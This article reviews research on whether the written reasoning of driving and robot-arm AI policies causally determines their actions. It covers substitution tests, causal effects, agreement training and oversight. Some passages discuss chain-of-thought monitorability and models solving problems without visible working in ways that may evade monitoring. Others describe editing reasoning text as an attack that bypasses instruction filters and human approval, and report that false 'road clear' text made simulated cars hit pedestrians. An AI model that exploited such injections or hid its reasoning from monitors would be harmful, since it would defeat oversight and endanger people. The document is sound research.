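The trajectory changed in the direction each sentence called for. By contrast, ORION, another driving model in the study, planned to go slightly faster after text about a pedestrian in its lane. Text repeating the word "depicts" slowed ORION about twice as much as a passage it had written before braking. Yet in ordinary driving, ORION's text and movements agreed more often than Alpamayo's, so counting how often they agree, as the braking analysis did, can be misleading.

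Nguyen and colleagues also put real obstacles in the simulated road and told Alpamayo the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. Even with the false text, it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text overrode the images only when the obstacle was fairly inconspicuous.

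Alpamayo learned from real camera images, so it may process CARLA's simulated images less accurately and rely more on its text there. The researchers therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits. They also found that Alpamayo often still generates text about slowing down after the car has almost stopped, which supports the harmless explanation of the braking totals.

### Which differences could explain the conflict?

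| | Chembu and colleagues | Karnik and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | One real, easy scene | 888 reconstructed drives, 300 of them hard | Computer-generated roads |
| Test | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Both |
| Text | Five invented rationales | The model's own likely words | Invented sentences in the model's style |
| Measure | Planned paths compared by eye | Collisions and distance from the human route | Distance in metres |
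| Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 | None visible | Modest | Strong |

The VLADriveBench results rule out some simple explanations for the disagreement. Invented text can change Alpamayo's trajectory, so the text doesn't have to be something the model was likely to write. The effect also appears in open-loop tests and on an empty road, so it doesn't require closed-loop testing or a difficult scene.

Differences in measurement could explain part of the conflict. At 8.5 metres per second, the top speed in the CARLA tests, a car covers 17 metres in two seconds. A change of 0.35 metres is about 2% of that, so the two paths would look almost the same on a plot. In a closed loop, the car replans many times from its new position and speed, and the small differences can add up to 20 metres. The paths in CausalDriveBench could therefore have differed slightly, with effects that would appear only if the car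 kept driving.

That explanation can't account for the left and right turns, which would have been obvious on a plot if Alpamayo had followed them. Perhaps text can change the model's speed but not its direction, since VLADriveBench tested only speed. The explanation also can't account for why hiding the images had no effect. If Alpamayo relies more on its text when the images are less informative, as the obstacle tests suggest, the five paths should have spread furthest apart with no images. Both results would make sense if the rationales were inserted incorrectly or if the waypoints never came from the decoder.

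One experiment could decide between these explanations. Researchers would use the method of Nguyen and colleagues to insert the five CausalDriveBench rationales, both in the original green-light scene and at matching moments in the AlpaSim clips. They would keep the images, past motion and random noise fixed, and measure how far each planned path shifts forwards and sideways. As a check, they would also reinsert the model's own sentence.

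If the paths separate by a few tens of centimetres at the green light, the original plots were too coarse to show the effect. If they separate by metres, the original insertion probably failed. If they separate only in the hard clips, Alpamayo uses its text mainly when the images don't make the right action clear. If they don't separate at the green light or in the hard clips, the strong effect in VLADriveBench probably depends on CARLA's artificial images, and the gains from steering would need another explanation.

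## Training a policy to follow its own stated plan

The link between text and action in policies such as DeepThinkVLA may be weak because training doesn't force the network to use the text it generates. Several teams have tried to strengthen the link by changing how the plan enters the network or by favouring actions that agree with the plan.

### A plan that the arm ignored

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma et al., 2026) presents a version of π0.5 that plans in numbers instead of sentences. Its language model writes up to seven waypoints. Each specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and the number of steps to get there. A separate action head turns each waypoint into movements. It receives the waypoint as a few extra input tokens and can also attend to the images and the instruction.

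To test whether the head used the target position, the researchers erased it by replacing it with the arm's current position. They kept the images, instruction and random noise fixed, and compared the effect with that of drawing new noise:

S = (median change in the movements after erasing the target) / (median change after drawing new noise)

S was 0.6%. Swapping the camera image changed the movements by 281% of the noise effect, and swapping the instruction by 158%, so the head responded strongly to its other inputs. The researchers then erased every target throughout 500 episodes of LIBERO's long tasks, so that the plan at every waypoint was to stay in place, and the success rate stayed at 91.0%.

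Comparing the original plans with the robot's movements might not show whether the policy follows its plans. The planner and the action head were trained on the same demonstrations, so the plans and movements would tend to match even if the action head did not use the plans.

### Making the plan count without blinding the robot

Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the target into every layer of the action head, as a displacement from the arm's current position. The head followed the plan far too closely. In training, the displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the head has to predict. If the target is ten centimetres away and the head has ten steps, it can output one centimetre per step and be nearly right without using the images. At run time the planner predicts the targets, and a head that doesn't use the images can't correct the planner's errors.

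The researchers' final design, normalized goal modulation, still feeds the displacement into every layer, but only during the early, coarse steps in which the head turns noise into movements. In training, the researchers add noise to the target but leave the correct movements unchanged, so the head learns to treat the target as approximate and check it against the images. In 15% of examples, they replace the target with a signal meaning "no goal", which works like reasoning dropout. The table shows results on LIBERO's long tasks.

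| How the target reaches the action head | Sensitivity to the target (S) | Response to the image, relative to first row | Success | Points lost when target erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few input tokens | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Every layer, unrestricted | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| Every layer, restricted | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

The middle row shows why measuring a policy's dependence on its plan isn't enough. That policy was the most sensitive to its plan and lost the most when the plan was erased, yet it failed 85% of the time, always by running out of time. It used a slower planner than the other two policies, but the planner can't explain the high failure rate, because the two planners scored within about a point of each other with ordinary input tokens.

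The restricted design gained 5.2 points, more than three standard errors, although the researchers trained each version only once. Erasing its targets lowered its success rate by 7.4 points to 88.8%, slightly below the original policy. The gain therefore seems to depend on reading the plan at run time, unlike the gains from reasoning dropout that Chen and colleagues found on LIBERO. However, an erased target is a false instruction to stay still, so some of the drop may come from following a bad plan. Running the policy with the "no goal" signal would measure the run-time effect more fairly.

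On a physical robot with two arms, the restricted design succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 46 for ordinary input tokens, a difference that could be due to chance. Each waypoint covers at most about a second and a half of movement. The waypoints resemble the gripper paths that helped most in the ERVLA team's tests, so the result may not apply to a sentence about which object to fetch.

Changing the training data can also make a policy's movements depend on the text. In *RoboThink* (2026), a separate reasoning model monitors the robot and sends corrections such as "push right, slightly". For each situation, the training data include the right correction, a correction meant for a different error, and no correction, each paired with the movement that fits it. The images are the same in all three cases, so the network has to use the text to predict the movement.

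### Choosing the action that matches the text

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, left the network unchanged and filtered its actions. Their policy, based on π0, writes a list of steps, notes which are done and names the next one, such as picking up the soup. It then acts until it switches back to writing. A version trained on ten long LIBERO tasks always wrote a correct plan on familiar tasks, and most failures came from the movements. For example, the arm might pick up the cream cheese after the policy had written "soup".

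Their method, SEAL, works as follows each time the policy has written its next step:

1. The policy generates ten candidate sequences of movements, which differ because of random sampling.
2. Ten copies of the simulator play the candidates out.
3. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, compares images of each outcome with the written step and judges whether the step succeeded.
4. The robot uses the first sequence that GPT-4o approves.

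The table compares the same policy with and without this selection. The researchers trained it on all 100 tasks from LIBERO-90 and the long suite, and ran 50 trials of each test task.

| Test | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar long tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Instructions reworded | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 81% | 91% |
| Other objects added or replaced | 91% | 98% |
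| New background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 38% | 53% |

Selection helps only if at least one candidate is good. On new combinations, a policy trained on only the ten long tasks succeeded 18% of the time without selection and 16% with it. Even the policy trained on 100 tasks rarely completed two of the combinations involving a milk carton, and selection raised its success rate on them only to 4%.

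SEAL's predictions are also perfect in the simulator, because the copies behave exactly like the test environment. A physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital replica, and Wu and colleagues didn't test either. Each GPT-4o check takes seven to ten seconds. The checks run in the background, but a physical arm might still have to wait for them.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from matching the actions to the written step. If that step is correct, choosing a sequence that achieves it is much like trying ten times and keeping a success. A verifier given only the original instruction might do nearly as well. The researchers' other selection method used a learned score instead of GPT-4o, but they applied it to a policy that writes no text, so those results don't show how much the text matters.

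SEAL enforces agreement between the robot's text and its behaviour by checking ten candidates from the same network, whose weights it leaves unchanged. The check makes the behaviour match the text more often, but the text has no more influence on any one candidate than before, and a candidate can pass by luck.

### Rewarding agreement during training

Reinforcement learning can in principle change the network itself, but rewarding success alone may not strengthen the link between the plan and the actions. In DeepThinkVLA, it had no clear effect on how much the text helped. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, looked for a similar separation in Alpamayo 1.5. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the texts the model wrote before and after reinforcement learning differed, and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers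 then checked which version of the model planned a path closer to the human driver's.

The path's sideways error fell most reliably where the later text was better, but it also fell in scenes where both texts were equally wrong and in some where the earlier text was better. Paths can therefore improve without better reasoning. The text may still have influenced the paths, because training could have taught the action head to follow the same sentence more accurately. Splitting the 200 scenes by text quality also leaves few in each group.

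*Alpamayo-R1* reports that when NVIDIA rewarded a small version of its earlier model only for good reasoning, the reasoning text improved, but the planned paths got worse and agreed less with the text. NVIDIA therefore also rewards agreement between the reasoning and the paths. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists later driving systems with similar rewards.

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot-arm policy called CoRAct to match the movement and future gripper position it states in text. In each situation, the policy generates eight candidate actions from different random noise. Training rewards the actions that match the text and shifts the noise towards starting points that produce them, with the rest of the network frozen. Agreement between the text and the actions on the gripper's state rose from 70% to 92%, and the average position error fell from 0.40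 to 0.17 centimetres.

Success rose much less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. With about 500 trials per benchmark, neither gain is clearly larger than chance variation. The reward also compared the actions with the annotated text, which software had derived from the demonstrator's motion. Matching that text meant moving like the demonstrator, so any gain could come from better imitation, whether or not the policy relied more on its text.

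### A critic that checks each step of the reasoning

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between the final decision and the action isn't enough, because the earlier reasoning may still be false or disconnected. Their own driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield", followed by 24 points for the next six seconds of driving. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to judge five links:

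- from the camera image to the description
- from the description to the justification
- from the justification to the manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the planned path
- from the justification directly to the planned path

The critic learned from 40,000 examples, some with deliberately inserted contradictions, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had labelled. On a sample of 100, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. The reward for each attempt is

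reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log P(link is consistent) + format score

where the sum covers the five links and P is the critic's estimated probability. The logarithm makes a single bad link expensive. If the critic gives all five links a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0.

The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States. The last column is the share of outputs in which Gemini rated every link as consistent.

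| Reward | Trajectory error | Fully consistent |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Trajectory accuracy | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Match with reference reasoning and path | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Trajectory accuracy and critic | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The reported faithfulness gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between the last row and the two rows above it. Compared with using trajectory accuracy alone, adding the critic improved faithfulness, but trajectory error was about 4% higher. Gemini also supplied the labels used to train the critic, so part of the improvement may be specific to how Gemini rates faithfulness. Having people judge the final outputs would be a more independent test.

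The researchers also tried two rewards that more directly encouraged the policy to depend on its text. The first favoured text that made the policy's own path more probable than it would be without text. With this reward, 25.0% of outputs were fully consistent, slightly fewer than with imitation alone. The second favoured paths that were more probable with the policy's own text than with text for a different manoeuvre. With this one, 43.9% were fully consistent, about the same as when rewarding accuracy. So rewarding dependence on the text doesn't by itself produce text that makes sense.

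### Five altered scenes against three

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add a hazard to each, such as a fire on the road or a fallen cyclist. They then used Gemini to score whether the text identified the hazard, whether the path was a sensible response, and whether the text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard. A response counted as a success only if it received full marks.

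The policy trained with the critic passed the combined test in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore a difference of two scenes, which is too small to be evidence that the critic helped.

The separate scores are more informative. The critic-trained policy's path was a proper response in 21 scenes, compared with 10 for Alpamayo. But a policy with the same starting point, rewarded only for accurate paths, scored 16, so much of the advantage over Alpamayo probably comes from other differences between the models.

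The critic-trained policy's text received full marks in only 12 scenes, so in at least nine scenes the path was appropriate for the hazard although the text didn't fully describe it. Some of those texts may have been vague or partly right, but the pattern suggests that information from the image can affect the path without a correct written explanation.

### Matching text that didn't cause the action

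Even correct text may not determine the action. As with Alpamayo's braking statements, a red light could cause both the sentence about braking and the braking itself. A critic would then approve every link, even if the car would still brake after someone changed the sentence to "continue". Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a policy whose text determines its action should pass their checks, but that passing them doesn't show that the text determined the action.

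Training for agreement can even encourage this, because the policy can earn the reward either by making the path follow the text or by learning to predict the path it is about to take and describing it accurately. The policy can also pass by writing vaguely, because Gemini was instructed to accept a justification as consistent with the path if it made no specific claim about the motion.

A substitution test, which changes the plan and keeps everything else fixed, would separate these cases, but the researchers published none for the critic-trained policy. Xie and colleagues did run such a test, so their study is stronger evidence that training can increase a plan's influence, though their plan consists of numbers.

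### What a policy loses by following a wrong plan

A policy that depends on its plan also acts on the plan's errors. *In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a robot whose policy wrote a mistaken rationale about a door, approached the wrong side of it and failed at the first stage. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that inserting correct text repaired DeepThinkVLA's behaviour, while inserting incorrect text damaged it.

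Following a plan helps a policy only if the plan is right often enough. For example, a hypothetical policy might follow its plan closely and succeed 95% of the time when the plan is right and 5% when it is wrong. It would outperform a policy that ignores its plan and succeeds 85% of the time only if more than about 89% of its plans were right. In tests by Karnik and colleagues, DeepThinkVLA named objects correctly 94% of the time, but only 69% of its statements about holding an object were true. At these hypothetical rates, following plans as accurate as its object names would give a success rate of about 90%, while following plans as accurate as its statements about holding an object would give about 67%.

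CoRAct's results fit this reasoning. On two VLABench tasks, training for agreement raised success from 24% to 26% and from 22% to 30% when the policy used its own text. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, corrected the text, the same training raised success from 52% to 66% and from 40% to 52%. The differences are too noisy to establish that agreement matters more with better text, but correcting the text clearly helped. CoRAct also reports that the policy's text is still unreliable after something goes wrong, partly because the agreement training used only successful demonstrations.

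Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, varied the text's influence directly in Alpamayo 1.5, without retraining it. At each step in which the action head refines its path, they computed the refinement once with the text and once without it, then combined the two:

refinement used = without text + w · (with text − without text)

A weight w of 0 removes the text, 1 gives the original model, and values above 1 exaggerate the text's effect. The table shows human-based ratings on Waymo's driving benchmark, where higher is better, and two results from the AlpaSim simulator.

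| Weight w | Waymo rating | Planning error in AlpaSim | Drives passed in AlpaSim, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not reported | 1.13 | 243 |
| 0.5 | 8.21 | 1.05 | 254 |
| 1 | 8.24 | 1.17 | 252 |
| 1.5 | 8.12 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2 | 7.97 | Not reported | Not reported |

Increasing the text's influence above its original level lowered the Waymo rating. Halving the text's influence reduced the planning error in AlpaSim by 10%, and removing the text reduced it slightly. When the car drove, the original model passed nine more scenes than the version without text and had 13 at-fault collisions, compared with 21. Both differences could be due to chance, but such measurements of the text's run-time effect in a driving policy with fixed weights are rare.

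The harm at high weights doesn't show that a policy trained to depend more on its text would drive worse. Alpamayo was never trained with exaggerated text effects, and pushing a network beyond its usual range can damage its output regardless of the text's content.

Training a model's actions to agree with its reasoning may have side effects too. On the causal questions in CausalDriveBench, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points below the language model it was built from. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward for agreement caused the drop, but they compared only three driving models trained with reinforcement learning, and those models also differed in other ways.

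Seo and Joa's solution is a small controller that sets the text's weight at each refinement step, trained using scores of the finished paths. With the controller, the model passed 262 of the 300 drives, ten more than the original model, but with only one run per scene, that difference could be due to chance. In one scene, Alpamayo's text called for a lane change when there was no lane to move into. The original model followed the text off the recorded route, while the controller reduced the text's influence.

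## When stated reasoning can be called a cause of the action

Deleting a plan, swapping an object name and halving the weight of a driving model's text all change the reasoning text or its influence, but they test different things. Whether the text caused an action depends on how the image and instruction can influence the movement, and on what the experimenter compares.

### Two routes to the action

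In a causal graph, an arrow means that one thing can directly change another. A policy that reasons before acting writes its reasoning text from the image and the instruction, so arrows run from both to the text, and another runs from the text to the action. Arrows also run directly from the image and the instruction to the action, because the network still has both in its input when it computes the movement. In a decide-then-explain policy, the arrow runs from the action to the text, so editing the text cannot change the action it explains.

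The graph describes one decision by a policy that has finished training. Training on reasoning affects the strength of every arrow in the graph, including the direct ones, but is not itself an arrow. A robot may grasp cups reliably because it learned to write about them during training, even if the sentence it writes before a particular grasp has no influence on that grasp.

A substitution test replaces the reasoning text r with another text r′, an intervention written do(r = r′). This removes the arrows pointing to the text in the causal graph, because the image no longer determines the words.

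### Direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013) explains the difference between total and direct effects using a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes the aspirin's effect, while its direct effect is the effect it has when aspirin intake is held fixed.

For a robot, the instruction plays the part of the drug and the reasoning text the part of the aspirin. Let Y(l, r) be the success rate with instruction l and text r, and let R(l) be the text that the policy writes when it reads l. Replacing a false instruction l* with the correct one l then has three effects:

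- total effect = Y(l, R(l)) − Y(l*, R(l*))
- direct effect = Y(l, R(l*)) − Y(l*, R(l*))
- indirect effect = Y(l*, R(l)) − Y(l*, R(l*))

To measure the direct effect, an experimenter corrects the false instruction but keeps the text the policy wrote from it. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter keeps the false instruction but supplies the text the policy would have written from the correct one. Pearl calls these natural effects because the policy would write either text itself. To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter fixes the text at a chosen value, such as "move left" in every trial.

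Natural effects are much easier to measure in a robot policy than in patients, because researchers can load the same weights and camera image twice. In a drug study, they can rarely test the same people with and without the drug.

The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time if either the instruction or the text is right, and 10% of the time if both are wrong. The total, direct and indirect effects are then all 80 points. If the policy instead needs both to be right, the total effect is still 80 points, but the direct and indirect effects are both zero. Asking what percentage of an action "comes from" the text therefore makes little sense without naming the comparison. The rescue in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* measured an indirect effect of 47.8 points out of a total of 85.8. The other 38.0 points are the loss from a false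 instruction when the text is right, which is different from the direct effect as defined here.

### The strict case

Foutter and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as the case in which all influence on the action runs through the text. In their driving policy, the text ends with a manoeuvre m, such as "lane keeping". If someone overwrites it with another manoeuvre m′, the definition requires that

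p(a | do(m = m′), o, l) = p(a | m′)

A driving policy's stated reasoning can be called a cause of its action only if changing "lane keeping" to "turn right" makes the car turn right, and the policy cannot bypass the reasoning and use the image directly to keep the car in its lane.

Taken literally, the equation requires the action to depend only on the text. This is too strict, because the words "turn right" don't describe the shape of the junction, which the car must get from the image to make the turn. The equation is also too weak, because a policy that always turned left after writing "turn right" would satisfy it. The definition also needs to require that the action match what the words mean, which Foutter and colleagues clearly intend.

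A more useful standard for robots is that the text determines a particular choice and the image supplies the details. If the text names the carrot, the arm should go to the carrot, even when the instruction alone would have sent it to the sponge. If the carrot is moved, the arm should go to its new position. π0.5 meets part of this standard by design, because the original instruction can affect its movements only through the written subtask.

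Foutter and colleagues also illustrate faithfulness with a car that writes that a fallen tree blocks its lane, then changes lanes. If the tree were gone, the car should drive straight on. That requirement is reasonable, but testing it measures a total effect, because removing the tree changes the image. A policy would pass even if it steered around the tree using the image alone and wrote the sentence separately. To isolate the effect of the text, the experimenter has to leave the tree in place and change the sentence.

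### When the robot does as well without its text

Text may influence a policy's actions even if success stays the same when researchers remove it, because the policy may switch to another source of information when the text is missing. Without its text, DeepThinkVLA lost only half a point on ordinary LIBERO, yet false object names in the text lowered success by about 20 points where only language determined the goal. An average can also hide effects that cancel out, if the text makes some episodes succeed and as many others fail.

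*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between accuracy and influence in a language model. Gemma-2-9B answered 99% of a set of logic problems correctly. When the researchers corrupted a step of its reasoning and cut off everything after it, the model's preference for the right answer over the alternatives grew by about half. The paper describes the reasoning as a rationalisation written after the fact, but the change in preference is too large for the reasoning to have had no effect. The original reasoning may have been weakening the model's preference for the right answer, though some of the change could come from the shorter text.

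### When an edit changes the action

If editing a policy's stated reasoning changes its action, the edit had an effect, but this does not show that the policy used the meaning of the words. The action may have changed because the new text was unfamiliar, had a different length or reached the network in an unusual format. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, for example, the inserted text had doubled opening and closing markers, which alone may have affected success.

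Researchers need to compare several edits to the reasoning at the same moment, with the image and random noise fixed, to tell whether the action changes because the meaning changed or because any edit to the text disturbs the policy. Ye and colleagues included paraphrases as controls in their language-model tests, and the same control would work for a robot.

| Text inserted | If the policy uses the meaning | If unfamiliar text merely disturbs it |
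|---|---|---|
| Its own text, put back | Same movement | Same movement, unless the insertion itself interferes |
| A paraphrase | Nearly the same movement | The movement may change |
| The name of another object in the scene | The arm goes to that object | The movement changes in no consistent direction |

Researchers also need to score whether the robot achieves the goal named in the edited text. Otherwise, a robot that follows the edit and fetches the object it names instead of the original one counts as a failure, just like a robot that drops everything.

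### When the text and the action agree

A robot's stated reasoning and its action may agree because they share a common cause, which statisticians call a confounder. For example, a red light could prompt both a car's sentence about braking and the braking itself. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists the absence of confounding between the intermediate variable (here, the stated reasoning) and the outcome (the action) among the standard assumptions for separating direct from indirect effects. The assumption can hold once the analysis accounts for known common causes, but counting how often a robot's words and movements agree does not account for them.

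If a policy samples its words at random, researchers could test whether the text affects the action without editing the text. They could give the policy one image and instruction, let it write 50 texts, and compute an action from each. Because the sampling is independent of whatever else affects the action, a consistent difference between the actions after "move left" and those after "move right" would have to come from the text. Unlike most edits, these would be sentences the policy really writes. The method fails if the policy always writes the same thing, and the texts may differ in more than the direction, so the direction itself may not explain the difference in actions.

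### A worked example with 100 tasks

A large effect of wrong text does not show that the policy's own text improves its actions. Only the run-time effect measures that.

An invented set of 100 tasks shows how far apart the answers can be. In 80 tasks, the image settles the goal because there is only one sensible thing to do, and the policy succeeds 90% of the time whatever its text contains. In the other 20, several objects would fit and only language settles the goal. There, the policy succeeds 90% of the time if its text names the right object and 10% if it names a wrong one. Its own text is right three quarters of the time, so its success rate on these tasks is

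0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%

Suppose the policy has also learned to act without reasoning text, and that it succeeds in 70% of these tasks when it uses the instruction directly. The table gives the expected number of successes.

| Text at run time | 80 tasks settled by the image | 20 tasks settled by language | All 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 72 | 14 | 86 | |
| None | 72 | 14 | 86 | 0 |
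| Swapped for a wrong object | 72 | 2 | 74 | −12 |
| Corrected | 72 | 18 | 90 | +4 |

Dropping the text suggests that it is useless, swapping it suggests that it controls the robot, and correcting it suggests that better text would help a little. All three results are correct for the same network, because each test measures something different. Dropping the text makes no overall difference partly because of how accurate the text happens to be. If the policy named the right object 90% of the time, writing the text would add 2.4 points overall, and at 60% it would subtract 2.4 points, although the network would depend on the text as much as it does now.

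The size of each effect also depends on the mix of tasks. Swapping the text would lower overall success by 3 points instead of 12 if language settled the goal in only 5% of tasks, and by 60 points if it did so in every task. With the mixed set, a researcher would need about 530 episodes per condition for the four-point gain from correction to reach two standard errors. With only the tasks where language settles the goal, 30 episodes per condition would be enough.

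Real benchmarks mix different kinds of tasks too, and the differences between LIBERO's suites are only a rough guide. Within the goal suite, the name swaps in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* lowered the score by 40 points on turning on the stove but did not lower it on putting the bowl on the cabinet.

### Why harder tasks may not make a robot's text matter more

In language models, written reasoning seems to matter more as tasks get harder. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took a model's correct solutions, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. When the error was an altered number, Gemma-2-9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. With other kinds of error, the rate ranged from 7.5% to 53.7% across the subjects of one multiple-choice exam.

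Some of this may be because any disturbance is more likely to spoil a hard calculation than an easy one. But the continuations that went wrong also reused more of the inserted words, which suggests that the model was following them. How hard a problem is depends on the model and its training. A model trained specifically to reason followed the errors much less often, in 3% to 17% of cases depending on the set of problems.

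Newer models can also solve harder problems without written working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without written working, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes.

Comparing robot policies with language models is risky because they differ in several ways. A language model working through a long sum may have its intermediate results only in the text. A robot gets a new image at each decision, so it can locate a cup again even if its last sentence gave the wrong location. The robot policy also learns to produce its text by imitating annotations, which may not contain the steps the network needs. And a robot task can be hard because the camera has moved or the object is slippery, and a sentence about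 the next subtask does little to solve either problem.

The closest robotic equivalent of the long sum is a memory task, such as counting button presses. For robots, then, the text probably matters more when more of the information needed for the action is available only through words. The failure rate is probably a poor guide to when the text matters.

### Predicting the next action

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes oversight as tracking what AI agents do while in use and understanding what happened after an incident. Reasoning text could serve both purposes, but each needs different evidence, as does correcting a robot by editing its text.

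Someone standing next to a robot arm mainly wants to know where it will move next. If the image reliably produces both the text and the movement, the text can be a good warning without causing the movement. The right test is whether people predict the next movement better from the text and image together than from the image alone. Without that comparison, a high score might only mean that the movement was obvious. The test should include failures and unfamiliar scenes, because text that matches the movement in successful runs may not match it there.

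How well stated reasoning predicts behavior also has to be measured separately. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined language models trained to reason more briefly. Their reasoning usually became less useful for predicting their answers to related questions, but remained mostly as useful for detecting when something the researchers had planted influenced an answer.

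### Correcting the robot by editing its text

To count as a cause of the action, stated reasoning must affect what the robot does, and the effect must match what the text means. An experimenter can test this by finding episodes in which the policy's own text is wrong, correcting it, and checking whether the robot then does what the new text describes. The test also needs two comparisons, pausing the robot without changing the text and putting the same advice in the instruction. The text can pass this test even if it doesn't normally help the policy. In the worked example, correcting the text let an operator add 20 points on the tasks settled by language, although the text the policy wrote unaided added nothing.

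Editable reasoning text is also a security risk. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* points out that safeguards such as command filters and human approval usually check the instruction, not the reasoning text. An attacker who could rewrite that text inside the control software would not need to enter the room or alter the camera image. Tests of correction should therefore also measure how far the robot follows a harmful edit that the camera image plainly contradicts.

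### Explaining an accident afterwards

An explanation of an accident has to concern one particular event, which is much harder to establish than an average effect. Suppose a car hits an obstacle in 30 of 100 simulated runs with its own text, and in 10 of 100 with corrected text. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, use a formula from epidemiology that applies to such cases:

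minimum share due to the text = (30 − 10) / 30 = 67%

If no more than 10 collisions would have happened without the text's influence, at least 20 of the 30 involved it, but the experiment can't show which ones. Rerunning a trial with the same random numbers doesn't solve this for a language model, because a small early change can alter which words it samples later, and the two runs then differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

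If a robot recorded its images, text and random noise before an accident, investigators can recompute a single movement with a different sentence and see exactly what changes. This can establish that the words "road clear" made a self-driving car accelerate at that moment, compared with a specified alternative such as "pedestrian ahead". Whether the collision would still have happened is less certain, because each changed movement leads to new images and new text. Investigators would need to run many replays in an accurate simulator, and the result would be a probability.

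Even text that did cause the action may leave out the reason. Bürger and colleagues asked language models to diagnose difficult cases of thyroid disease. They studied cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without writing first, so the text could not be a rationalisation of an answer it already had. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, but the text almost never gave it as a reason. When the researchers added the patient's sex only after the model had written its text, the effect on the answer was about 7% of the usual size, so sex had influenced the answer mostly by changing what the model wrote.

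A shadow on the road could affect a car in the same way, making it more likely to write "obstacle ahead" and brake, without mentioning the shadow. Editing the sentence would correctly show that it caused the braking, but an investigator who stopped there would miss the shadow's effect. To find it, the investigator would also need to remove the shadow from the recorded image and check whether both the sentence and the braking change.

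Looking inside the network can suggest which image features to test, but it can't replace the test. Ye and colleagues could read the nesting depth of brackets from Gemma's internal features with 82% accuracy, even though the model got every answer wrong on that task.
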